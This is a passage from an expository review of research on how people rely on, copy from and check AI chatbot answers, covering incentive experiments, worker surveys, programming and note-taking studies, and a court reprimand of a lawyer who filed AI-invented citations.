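Other experiments suggest that money can reduce reliance, as higher pay did in the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Marcoccia and colleagues found that when money was at stake, people asked for AI advice less often, overrode it more and gave more accurate answers. But they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI. Because the advice in these experiments was wrong, any drop in reliance would have helped, so the results can't show whether people had become better at telling good advice from bad, as participants did in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

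Paying people a bonus for accuracy doesn't always improve their accuracy or reduce overreliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment that offered human raters such a bonus, both when they worked alone and when an AI helped them. Those working alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, which was not a significant difference. With AI help, accuracy was slightly lower with the bonus than without it, but this difference was not significant either. The bonus also did not significantly reduce overreliance.

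The result for raters working alone serves as a manipulation check. If the bonus barely improved their judgements, either they were already trying hard or trying harder didn't help. Either way, the bonus would probably not make raters much better at catching the AI's errors. Shaw and Nave's participants had more room to improve, because many of them could solve the puzzles once they stopped to think.

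According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), little research has examined how incentives affect people who have AI advice. The paper also cites earlier research in which paid workers made more accurate judgements when they were also asked to consider how their peers would respond. Pay may therefore work better when people are also prompted to consider a question from another perspective.

### Enjoying thought and trusting AI

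Need for cognition is a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave measured it with five items and trust in AI with three. The table gives odds ratios for a score one standard deviation higher on each measure, so a ratio above 1 means the behavior was more common among people with higher scores.

| | Trust in AI | Need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot, Study 1 | 1.64 | 0.65 |
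| Followed it after opening it, Study 1 | 3.47 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Followed it after opening it, Study 2 | 2.5 | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Surrendered rather than correctly overrode it, all studies | 4.36 | 0.46 |

Trust in AI predicted reliance in every comparison. People who had more trust used the chatbot more in Study 1 and followed more of its wrong answers once they had opened it.

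Need for cognition had a less consistent effect. In Study 1, people who enjoyed thinking were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not significantly less likely to follow it once they had asked it a question. They seem to have avoided some of its errors by asking it less often.

The link is much stronger in the pooled analysis, partly because it has more data, from 1,372 people. The estimate from Study 1 alone was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. But the pooled comparison also counts only overrides that led to the right answer. People who enjoy thinking may be better at these puzzles, and so more likely to find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. Fluid intelligence, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute test, had an even stronger link with correct overrides.

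One of Shaw and Nave's results is far less certain than it looks. In Study 2, regular users of the chatbot scored slightly lower on need for cognition than people who rarely or never used it (3.36 against 3.57), with a p-value below one in a billion. The test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which can't exceed the number of people compared. Only 485 people took part, so the test must have counted each of them several times. Another test of the same link in Study 2 gave p = 0.101.

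The result for trust is also weaker because participants filled in the questionnaires after the puzzles. Catching the chatbot's mistakes might have lowered the trust they reported, so low trust could be partly a result of overriding the chatbot. This is less of a problem for need for cognition, which is less likely to change in a few minutes.

In Study 2, the time limit did not significantly change how strongly either trust or need for cognition predicted following the chatbot. There was therefore no sign that a deadline does more harm to people who dislike thinking, even though they are less inclined to check answers in the first place.

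In Study 1, Shaw and Nave also measured the need for cognitive closure, the desire for a definite answer and an end to uncertainty. People who scored higher on it didn't use the chatbot more, but they followed its answers more often when they did use it (odds ratio 2.11, p = 0.036). The experiment produced many questionnaire results, so one with this p-value could easily be due to chance. The link is still plausible, because a chatbot gives a definite answer and checking it may reopen the question.

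### Learning the material or beating other students

People can be highly motivated and still use a chatbot badly. *Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Laura Schmidt, Niklas Obergassel and Julian Roelle published as *AIming High* in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*. The researchers asked 104 university students to spend 20 minutes using ChatGPT to learn four concepts from social psychology, including the mere exposure effect (people's tendency to like things more once they are familiar).

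The researchers gave one group a mastery goal, telling them to gain a deep understanding and to count the session a success if they felt they had learned a lot. They gave the other group a performance goal, telling them to learn more than the other participants and beat them on the final test. Everyone restated the instructions in their own words and received reminders every five minutes. Students couldn't take notes. They then answered 12 open-ended questions, and the researchers sorted every prompt from the chat logs into categories.

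Students with the mastery goal learned more about the concepts. Those with the performance goal often asked ChatGPT for details that might sound impressive, such as who coined a term or when a famous study came out, and then put them in their test answers. They also felt more pressure and tension. The groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or interest, or on questions about applying the concepts to new situations.

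Petrova mentions no measure of whether students checked ChatGPT's answers, and the researchers couldn't tell how closely students read them. The experiment is therefore evidence only about what people ask a chatbot for. It may still bear on errors, because a student who collects names and dates has more small facts to get wrong. Names and dates are quick to look up, but a student racing to collect more of them than everyone else may not want to stop to check.

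The performance goal gave students a different reason to study and also made them tense, so stress could partly explain their weaker results. Both groups used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether competition does more harm with a chatbot than with a textbook.

### What workers say stops them

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people in a range of occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all used ChatGPT. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically in 59% of them.

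Critical thinking in this survey covers more than verification, since it includes setting goals and rewriting prompts. When workers explained what they did, 114 of them described comparing the AI's output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described checking the sources it cited. The researchers also sorted workers' explanations of what got in the way of critical thinking:

| Obstacle | Workers who mentioned it |
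|---|---|
| Trusting or relying on the AI | 83 |
| Difficulty getting the AI to improve its response | 72 |
| Difficulty judging the response, for example from lack of knowledge | 58 |
| A trivial task | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| AI output that was secondary to the main goal | 14 |
| Not part of their job | 11 |

These numbers come from open-ended answers, so they cover only the obstacles people thought to mention. A worker who was short of time but wrote only about trusting ChatGPT would not be among the 44, so the ranking is a rough guide to how common each obstacle is.

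Lack of time can be hard to separate from motivation at work, because employers decide what to reward. One sales representative said, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". Checking AI answers would have made that quota harder to meet. Briana Vecchione, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, suggested in Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* that demands to produce could lead workers with a deadline to engage less critically.

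A worker who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team. This makes sense if those colleagues do check the work, but they may assume the writer already has, in which case nobody checks it.

Workers skipped critical thinking when the stakes were low, as with social media posts and meeting summaries, but 116 said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. One, who was writing professional development records for a pharmacist's review, double-checked them for fear of suspension. Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may lose the skill from lack of practice. The checking rule doesn't account for this possible loss, and the survey didn't test whether it occurs.

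For each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, the odds that a worker reported thinking critically about a task fell by half. One more point would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Workers who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported more critical thinking.

General trust in AI did not predict critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence in the AI on the particular task. This differs from Shaw and Nave's results, but their participants solved only one kind of puzzle, so their general trust may have reflected confidence in the chatbot's answers to those puzzles.

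In Lee and colleagues' study, workers who described themselves as more reflective also reported more critical thinking. This seems to support the importance of thinking style more strongly than Shaw and Nave's experiments did, although the workers supplied both ratings, and someone who likes to think of themselves as reflective will probably describe their work that way.

The survey also asked whether AI had changed the effort of different kinds of thinking. Workers said that evaluating and quality-checking took less effort with AI in 55% of tasks, compared with 79% for understanding and organizing information. Those more confident in the AI reported that the effort of evaluation fell more, while those more confident in themselves reported that it fell less. Less effort could mean that the AI made evaluation easier or that people did less of it. Lee and colleagues noticed that some workers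 confused the effort of using AI with the effort of thinking critically about it.

The researchers also avoid claiming that confidence causes people to think less. A worker who has checked a hundred of ChatGPT's meeting summaries and found them accurate has good reason to be confident and to check fewer of the later ones. The survey didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't distinguish that worker from one who has never checked a summary.

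## Copying and pasting chatbot text in writing, planning and programming

Copying is easy to observe, but it doesn't reliably show that someone didn't check a chatbot's answer. A person may check a summary before pasting it into an email or correct it afterwards, and someone who never pastes can still retype a wrong answer.

Counting how many students paste chatbot text doesn't show how many checked it or how many repeated its mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives four history students the wrong date, 1807. The first pastes the sentence, looks up the date and changes it to 1833. The second looks up the date before pasting, but misreads the entry and keeps 1807. The third pastes the sentence without checking, and the fourth uses 1807 in a sentence of their own, also without checking. Three students pasted, but only two checked the date, and three essays contain the wrong date, including the one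 by the student who didn't paste.

Telling these students apart takes a much fuller log:

| What the log records | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The pasted text and where it came from | Whether it was the chatbot's text, the student's own notes or the assignment |
| Pages opened before and after the paste | Whether the student tried to check |
| Edits to the pasted passage | Whether the student changed the date or only the wording |
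| The final text, alongside a list of the chatbot's errors | Which errors survived |

Even this log would miss checks made from memory.

### Pasting while planning a trip

Liu and colleagues recorded most of this copying and pasting. They had 77 people from two universities work on three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot open beside the task page. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The chatbot was set up to make errors in every task and to defend them if anyone objected.

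| Task | Planted errors | Measure of overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking | How much worse people ranked with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarize a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 left in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 left in the plan |

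People had 15 minutes for each task. The researchers split the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar stretches. They then checked whether the people in each group tended to have high or low overreliance. Of 154 groups, 54 gave consistent results, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance.

In the trip task, people copied and pasted five or six times a minute during stretches typical of high overreliance, often moving a whole paragraph at a time and leaving it unedited. During stretches typical of low overreliance, they copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes typed or deleted text afterwards.

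Reading 600 words takes two or three minutes, so someone who pastes six 100-word paragraphs in a minute can't be reading them properly as they paste, though they could have read them beforehand or gone back to them later. Each stretch of time is also assigned the person's overreliance score for the whole task, so a burst of pasting in the fourth minute may not have introduced any of the errors.

Liu and colleagues' scoring of the trip plans probably strengthens the link between copying and overreliance, because people who paste more text take in more errors, even if they check better. If the chatbot's full itinerary contains all 20 errors, a careful person who pastes all of it and corrects 8 leaves 12 of the 20, for an overreliance score of 60%. A careless person who pastes a quarter of it, with 5 errors, and corrects none scores 25%. Dividing the errors left in the plan by the errors pasted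 would be a fairer test of checking.

In the summary task, people with high overreliance scrolled quickly to a prominent part of the page and copied or pasted a long block of text, while those with low overreliance moved the cursor to particular words and changed them. One participant with high overreliance gave the chatbot the article and, after a "rough review" too loose to catch altered details, judged its summary "basically consistent with the article".

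The remaining patterns were less related to copying. People with low overreliance tended to read the task page closely at the start of the summary and trip tasks. In the ranking task, they usually read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items on their own. People with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for item after item, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds.

Nine people with high overreliance in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and reworked a question to the chatbot. Liu and colleagues interpret this as doubt that didn't lead to a proper check. One participant who had argued with the chatbot about its ranking reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its answer, so questioning it would not have exposed the error. A real chatbot might have backed down when challenged, whether or not its answer was right.

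Liu and colleagues suggest that time pressure and weak motivation may explain why these people didn't look elsewhere, but their experiment can't test either explanation. They chose the time limit and task difficulty so that participants would need the chatbot to finish, told them to use it, and warned that careless work could reduce their pay. Because everyone worked under the same conditions, the experiment can't establish whether people would have pasted less if they'd had an hour. Some participants found time to edit, so the limit didn't force everyone to paste whole paragraphs, but those participants may have been faster readers with more time to spare.

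### An accident that blocked pasting

Two experiments at a German university came closer to testing the effect of pasting itself. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, gave students 45 minutes to learn basic Python programming through 24 short lessons, each with a practice question. The students took a 20-question test before and after the lessons. In each experiment, the researchers randomly gave some students a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 during the lessons. Nobody had it in the final test, where students earned one euro for each question they solved.

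During the first experiment, with 107 students, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's software was blocking copy and paste. They hadn't intended this. Three weeks later they repeated the experiment with 69 students and pasting enabled. These are the results in the paper's March 2025 version:

| | Paste blocked | Paste allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the chatbot per student | 4.45 | 7.71 |
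| Messages asking for a solution | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| Messages asking for an explanation | 31.3% | 18.4% |
| Practice questions solved, with chatbot | 16.3 | 18.0 |
| Practice questions solved, no chatbot | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| Improvement between tests, with chatbot | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Improvement between tests, no chatbot | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Students asked for explanations about as often when they could paste as when they couldn't. Multiplying the number of messages by the share of each type gives about 1.4 requests for explanations per student in both experiments, while requests for solutions rose from 1.9 to 4.9. The share of requests for explanations fell because students asked for more solutions. When pasting was possible, 42% of requests for solutions came from students who hadn't yet tried the question.

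The effect on learning is harder to interpret. Among students with the chatbot, Lehmann and colleagues estimate that those who could paste solved 1.73 more practice questions. Each extra practice question went with 0.67 more correct answers in the final test. But among students who had solved the same number of practice questions, those who could paste got 1.41 fewer answers right. The two effects nearly cancel out:

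0.67 × 1.73 − 1.41 = −0.25

This overall difference of a quarter of a question was not significant. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students who could paste covered more topics but understood each one less. A simpler reading is that students learn less from a practice question the chatbot solves than from one they solve themselves, so the number solved became a worse measure of what they had learned.

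The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot but not the ability to paste, so any comparison between the experiments depends on the two sets of students being alike. Lehmann and colleagues argue that they were, because both came from the same pool, used the same laboratory in the same month and followed the same procedure. The students without a chatbot also didn't differ significantly between the experiments on either test or the practice questions.

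This is a good argument for the change in what students asked for. Requests for solutions more than doubled (p < 0.001), pasting makes such requests much easier, and a slight difference between the groups of students is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

The argument is weaker for the effect on learning. Among students without a chatbot, those in the second experiment solved 1.1 fewer questions in the final test than those in the first (6.8 against 7.9). That difference isn't significant in groups of this size, but it is almost as large as the 1.41 questions that Lehmann and colleagues attribute to pasting. The table can be used to correct for it roughly. Students with the chatbot improved by 0.6 questions more than students without it in the first experiment, and by 0.8 more in the second. On this comparison, pasting did not harm overall learning, although both figures are too uncertain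 to show that it helped. Lehmann and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and recommend repeating them in controlled experiments.

Neither experiment measured overreliance, because the chatbot could solve every exercise from its description. Students who pasted its code usually pasted a right answer. They risked learning less without noticing, and students with the chatbot did rate their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their test results would predict.

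Lehmann and colleagues also looked for copying in homework from two programming courses, where they had no record of students' chats. They compared each student's code with 50 ChatGPT answers to the same question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.42 to the closest ChatGPT answer and 0.71 to the closest classmate's answer. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions. But correct answers to a programming exercise often look alike, so similarity is weak evidence that a particular student copied, and it can't show whether the student tested the code first.

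### What students did with the code

*RelianceScope* (Jin, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tracked what students did with a chatbot's code. They analysed chats from 79 students in a web programming course who had 20 minutes to build a to-do list with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. The system saved the student's code after each burst of editing and made an extra record whenever a single edit exceeded two characters, which usually means a paste.

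The researchers divided the chats into 427 segments, each about one concept, and rated how actively students asked for help and how actively they used it. Pasting code unchanged, retyping it, or reading it and moving on counted as passive use. Renaming variables or correcting an error counted as active use. Students who experimented with the code or wrote their own version received the highest rating.

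In 44.0% of segments, students were passive both in asking the chatbot and in using its answer. These included 46 segments, about 11% of the total, in which students copied the instructions into the chatbot and pasted its answer into their code. One student, however, repeatedly gave the chatbot the instructions word for word but then wrote the code independently.

Students who already understood a central concept, according to a test beforehand, used the chatbot in much the same way as those who didn't, even though pasting is less risky for someone who can easily spot mistakes. Students' self-rated motivation was also not significantly related to how actively they asked for help or used it.

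In this study, even passive users who pasted code without reading it got a basic test of it with almost no effort. The page showed students what their app did, and they couldn't move to the next step while the code produced an error message. In the checking rule, t was close to zero for errors that stop a program from running. It was higher for errors that let it run but make it do the wrong thing, and Jin and colleagues didn't plant any of these to see who would notice.

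The true share of passive use may be higher than 44%. Jin and colleagues excluded 11 chat logs because the students had pasted code from elsewhere, presumably from another chatbot. These students may have relied on AI more than any of the others, but the logs recorded only their conversations with the course's own chatbot. The raters also agreed less often on how students used answers (71.6%) than on how they asked for help (83.6%).

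### Why students edit what they paste

Logs show that people edit pasted text, but not why they edit it. For *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 computer science students and asked them to mark what they had copied in their recent chats. They had used models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Most students who had a chatbot write essays or lab reports copied the result and made small changes. They avoided copying blindly because they feared low grades, either for missing the assignment's requirements or for triggering an AI detector. Some changes corrected errors, such as false data and bad citations, while others only adjusted the length or made the text fit the assignment. One student gave the same prompt to several chatbots and combined the best parts of their answers, partly because this made the essay slightly less likely to look AI-written.

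Editing pasted text doesn't always show care. Liu and colleagues found such editing among people with low overreliance, but these people had no AI detector to worry about. A student who rewords a paragraph to hide that a chatbot wrote it can leave every wrong date in place, and a keystroke log would still show plenty of editing.

Five of the students used chatbots to solve course quizzes. Four of them admitted that when a deadline was close, they copied the answers and never went back to them. With enough time, all five preferred to work through the chatbot's reasoning because they faced closed-book exams, and some also wanted to catch its mistakes. One said he studied a quiz properly if it was linked to an exam, but "otherwise, I just copy the answer". His decision seems to depend on the stakes as well as the time available.

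In programming projects, six of nine students pasted in the chatbot's code, ran it, gave the chatbot any error message and repeated this until the program worked. They wanted a finished program and cared little about how it worked. This routine catches only faults that stop the code from running, so it would miss an error such as averaging the wrong column of data.

These interviews allow a comparison of rushed and unrushed work, unlike the experiments that gave everyone the same time limit. But the evidence comes from a handful of students describing their own habits, and they chose which chats to share. Students may also find it easier to admit to copying when they can blame a deadline.

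### A lawyer who blamed a lost draft

The same problem is more serious when someone has to explain an error to a judge. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina publicly reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a former government lawyer with a 30-year career. He had filed a brief with invented quotations and inaccurate descriptions of earlier rulings. One citation referred to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. The opposing side spotted the problems.

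Renfer testified that he had been working on several filings and had accidentally saved one of them over his draft of the brief. When he discovered this on December 22, 2025, he "panicked" and used AI to catch up. He didn't go back to verify the quotations.

Losing a draft would raise v and panic could lower d, so this account is easy to fit to the checking rule, but Renfer gave it only after other explanations had failed. In his first written response, he called the errors clerical and said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Neither that response nor his opening statement at the hearing mentioned AI. He admitted using it only when the judge questioned him about the false passages.

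He also faced sanctions, which gave him a strong reason to present the failure as an accident. The court rejected his claim that he had acted unintentionally and treated his lack of candour as further evidence that he had acted knowingly. It didn't have to decide whether workload had caused the error, because a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief regardless of how they came to be included.

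Renfer himself said he "could have sworn" that he had edited the brief, which doesn't clearly point to a lack of time. A later deadline might not help someone who wrongly remembers having checked, because that is a different problem from deciding there is no time to check.

Even an honest explanation would be weak evidence about workload in general. Cases like this reach a judge because somebody found false citations, so they leave out busy lawyers who checked their briefs and less busy lawyers who didn't but were lucky. If 80% of lawyers caught with invented citations were overworked, but so were 80% of those who checked their citations, workload would not explain who checked.

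## Copying chatbot text into notes

A wrong date pasted into a student's notes can stay there for months because usually nobody else reads them. Opposing lawyers, by contrast, found the errors in Rudy Renfer's brief because they had good reason to read it closely. The student also has less reason to check notes because they earn no marks. But the student will return to the notes, perhaps to revise for an exam, and may then memorize the error. By then, a sentence from a chatbot may look no different from one the student took from a textbook.

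The checking rule suggests that leaving a note unchecked is often reasonable at first. Suppose the history student pastes the date 1807 into some notes and has a one-in-five chance of ever using it in an essay. A wrong date could cause an hour of rewriting if used, so the average loss from a wrong date in the notes is 12 minutes. Checking saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 12 = 0.48 minutes but takes 2 minutes, so it makes sense to wait. If the student later puts the date in an essay, the expected saving returns to 2.4 minutes and the check becomes worthwhile, but the student has to remember, weeks later, that they never checked it.

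### Why rephrasing helps memory

Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014), who compared typed and handwritten lecture notes, describe two benefits of taking notes. People learn while writing them (encoding), and they can go back to them later (external storage).

Students learn more from writing notes when they have to think. To summarize a page in two lines, a student must decide what matters, find words for it and connect it to what they already know. Pasting the page skips most of this work. The student still has notes to review later, but the notes include any mistakes on the page. Rephrasing might expose some of those mistakes. For example, a student putting the false claim that slavery ended in 1807 into their own words may wonder why abolitionists were still campaigning in the 1820s.

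Students pasted text from web pages into their notes long before chatbots. In *How Do High-Achieving Students Approach Web-Based, Copy and Paste Note Taking?*, Igo and Kiewra summarize earlier research in which most students pasted large sections and later recalled little of them. Students who could paste only a limited amount chose more carefully and seemed to learn more. LearnLab's *Note-Taking* describes an earlier study in which students with a copy-and-paste tool did as well as others on each test but appeared to forget more between the first test and a later one.

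### Chatbots and notes in English schools

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, tested what happens when pupils have both a chatbot and a notepad. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 to 15 from seven secondary schools in England and analysed results from 344. Most of the pupils left out had missed the second session.

Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Everyone studied one passage with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other passage, 184 pupils took notes without the chatbot, and 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad on the screen. The researchers didn't tell pupils that a test would follow. Three days later, pupils answered questions about facts in the text (literal retention) and about ideas they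 had to infer (comprehension). They also wrote down everything they could remember (free recall).

| Average score | Chatbot only, first group | Notes only, first group | Chatbot only, second group | Chatbot and notes, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal retention (out of 20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

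Pupils did significantly better on all three measures when they only took notes than when they only used the chatbot. Doing both also led to better literal retention (p = 0.040) and comprehension (p = 0.048) than using only the chatbot, but the gains were smaller, and free recall did not differ significantly. No pupils read a passage without taking notes or using the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed learning compared with reading alone.

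Many pupils with both tools copied the chatbot's text. Kreijkes and colleagues measured this with trigram overlap, the share of three-word sequences in one text that also appear in another. Of the 160 pupils, 41 (25.63%) had notes that overlapped with the chatbot's text by more than 70%, and 26 (16.25%) had notes that overlapped by more than 90%. Word counts would not have revealed the copying, because notes averaged 104 words with the chatbot and 101 without it.

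The researchers suggest that copying made note-taking less effective. This fits the test results, but the researchers don't report whether the pupils who copied most remembered least. Switching between a chatbot and a notepad could also have distracted pupils from the passage.

Low motivation is a more plausible explanation for the copying than lack of time. Pupils had no grade to earn and didn't expect a test, and among those who preferred using the chatbot without notes, the most common reason was that it did the work for them. Lack of time probably wasn't the cause, because pupils had at least ten minutes with a 385-word passage that takes about two minutes to read. But everyone worked under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show whether higher stakes would have reduced copying.

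Only six of the 4,929 prompts that pupils sent to the chatbot questioned its trustworthiness, but this count does not measure how often pupils checked its answers. They could compare an answer with the passage beside it without typing anything, and three pupils did notice errors, which they mentioned when explaining why they liked having notes as well. Checking elsewhere was harder, since the researchers treated opening another browser to look up answers as cheating. The passage could not help pupils check many answers, because the most common prompts asked for background or explanation that went beyond it.

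Kreijkes and colleagues didn't plant errors or score the notes for accuracy, so nobody knows how many mistakes the pupils copied. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current models, which probably make fewer mistakes when explaining a short passage.

### What trigram overlap can't show

Suppose a chatbot gives two students the sentence "Parliament abolished colonial slavery in 1807". It contains four trigrams:

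- Parliament abolished colonial
- abolished colonial slavery
- colonial slavery in
- slavery in 1807

One student pastes the sentence, looks up the date and corrects it. The other rewrites the sentence without checking it.

| Note | Trigrams shared with the chatbot | Overlap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament abolished colonial slavery in 1833 | 3 of 4 | 75% | Right |
| 1807: slavery ended in the colonies | 0 of 4 | 0% | Wrong |

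The student who checked has enough overlap to count as a heavy copier, while the one who repeated the chatbot's mistake has none. Trigram overlap is a good measure of copied wording, but it misses paraphrase and doesn't show whether anyone checked a claim. If a chatbot repeats phrases from a passage, a student who takes the same phrases directly from the passage will also seem to have copied the chatbot.

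The overlap also depends on whether the number of matching trigrams is divided by the total in the notes or the total in the answer. If a student pastes 50 words from a 300-word answer and writes nothing else, all 48 trigrams in the notes match the answer, so the overlap is 100%. Dividing by the 298 trigrams in the answer instead gives 16%. Kreijkes and colleagues don't say which total they used, but they describe an overlap above 90% as nearly complete copying, which suggests that they divided by the trigrams in the notes.

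The choice of what to divide by may explain why two studies of lecture notes seem to disagree. In their first experiment, Mueller and Oppenheimer found an average overlap with the lecture of 14.6% in typed notes and 8.8% in handwritten ones, and students with less overlap did better on the test. Chen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of lecture speed and note-taking on memory for educational material*, found that students with more overlap did better. But they divided the number of shared trigrams by the number in the lecture, so students who wrote more tended to have a higher overlap, and they also remembered more.

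Asking students to use their own words may not stop them copying. In their second experiment, Mueller and Oppenheimer told some laptop users not to write down the lecture word for word. These students' notes had an average overlap of 12.1% with the lecture, the same as the notes of laptop users who weren't told this.

### Keeping up with a lecture

A lecture puts note-takers under time pressure even without a deadline. A lecturer typically speaks about 150 words a minute, so a student who spends 20 seconds checking a sentence misses about 50 words. In the checking rule, v is high during the lecture and falls when it ends. It is therefore sensible to copy chatbot text during the lecture and check it afterwards, if the student does check it.

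Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, varied how much AI help people had during lectures. They recruited 30 people at the University of Michigan who said they found note-taking difficult. Each participant watched three videos of about ten minutes, with a different kind of AI help for each and no option to replay. One version gave them a transcript, another gave a short summary about every 15 seconds, and the third gave finished, structured notes every minute or two. Participants could type their own notes or drag in the AI's text.

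They had one minute after each video to tidy their notes. They then took a test without the notes and afterwards used the notes to revise their answers.

| AI help | Score without notes | Score after using notes | Words in notes | Dragged-in text later edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 11.9 | 13.3 | 144 | 26.3% |
| Short summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 | 170 | 40.0% |
| Finished notes | 10.3 | 12.1 | 301 | 8.0% |

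People scored highest with the short summaries and lowest with the finished notes, although the finished notes gave them the most text to look back on. Using their notes raised scores by 1.4 to 1.8 points in all three versions, so people with finished notes still scored lowest. One participant admitted to "zoning out" while the AI produced the notes.

The summaries also arrived sooner, while the lecturer was still on the same point, so their advantage may come partly from timing and not only from leaving more work for the note-taker.

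Chen and colleagues report that participants liked the finished notes best. They rated the finished notes as more enjoyable to read than the transcript and were more eager to use them again, but no usability rating differed significantly between the finished notes and the short summaries. When finished notes were available, ten people still typed all their own notes, while eight used only the AI's.

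Some participants dragged summaries into their notes because they had fallen behind. One described being able to "catch up by just dragging and dropping the summaries". This could be a sensible way to cope with a fast lecture, and people later edited 40% of the summaries they used. But as with pasted essays, they may have edited the text without checking whether it was correct.

AI text that people dragged into their notes had a button that opened the matching part of the transcript, so they could check it quickly. The researchers don't report how often people pressed it. At least one participant tested the AI by searching for a concept and comparing the result with what they expected, and trusted it less afterwards. The researchers had checked the summaries and finished notes for accuracy beforehand, so there were few if any errors for people to catch.

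Chen and colleagues didn't vary the pace of the lectures, so their experiment can't show whether people copy more when they are rushed. Chen, Murphy and colleagues varied the pace in a study without AI. In their first experiment, students typed notes while watching lectures at normal or double speed. Those at double speed wrote 950 words on average, compared with 1,764 at normal speed. Their notes contained 1.1% of the lecturer's three-word sequences and 12.1% of those on the slides, compared with 2.6% and 23.8% at normal speed.

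Students in that experiment copied less when they were hurried because they had to type every word. Dragging in an AI summary of any length takes only a moment, so a faster lecture might make students with AI copy more.

### From notes to essays

Copying a chatbot's text into notes doesn't always lead to copying it into an essay. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 university students learned about the internet and the power grid, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. For each topic, they had up to ten minutes to learn and take notes, then up to ten more to write an essay with their notes open.

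Only four of the 40 essays were mostly copied from the student's notes, three written after using ChatGPT and one after using Google. The researchers don't report how much of the notes students had pasted from ChatGPT. A student can paste a whole answer into their notes, then write the essay in their own words and still repeat an error from the answer, such as a wrong date.

A plagiarism checker found that, on average, 12.7% of an essay's text matched existing sources when students had used Google, compared with 1.9% when they had used ChatGPT. A checker that looks for matches on the web can easily miss text that a chatbot has just written, so the lower figure doesn't show that students copied less from ChatGPT.

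Essays written after using ChatGPT scored higher for accuracy than those written after using Google (4.08 against 3.60 out of 5). Accuracy was the only one of seven qualities that differed significantly (p = 0.040), and a test of all seven together was not significant. Divekar and colleagues planted no errors, and the time limits were the same with both tools, so the experiment doesn't show what hurried students do with a wrong answer.

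### Errors that stay in notes

Tiffany Li and her collaborators programmed a statistics-teaching chatbot to make some mistakes so they could see whether learners noticed, according to Stevens News. The resulting study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that the errors affected some learners more than others. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which learners often missed errors because they trusted the chatbot too much, had too much to think about or put short-term gains first. The last two reasons resemble mental strain and low motivation, but naming them as causes is weaker evidence than varying them in an experiment.

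Learners don't always absorb a chatbot's mistakes. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, people using a maths tutoring system still learned when all the AI's feedback was wrong, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent longer on the feedback. Those who knew more beforehand were better at recognizing wrong feedback. But constant errors are much easier to suspect than one wrong date in a page of otherwise accurate notes.

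*For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard to catch. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Clinicians have a professional duty to get a patient's record right, whereas a student can skip the review without anyone knowing.

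*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* examined which interpreting errors appeared in notes written by two AI systems. The researchers wrote five medical conversations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate errors and had medical students act them out. Because the AI systems wrote the notes, the study couldn't show what people choose to copy or whether they check it.

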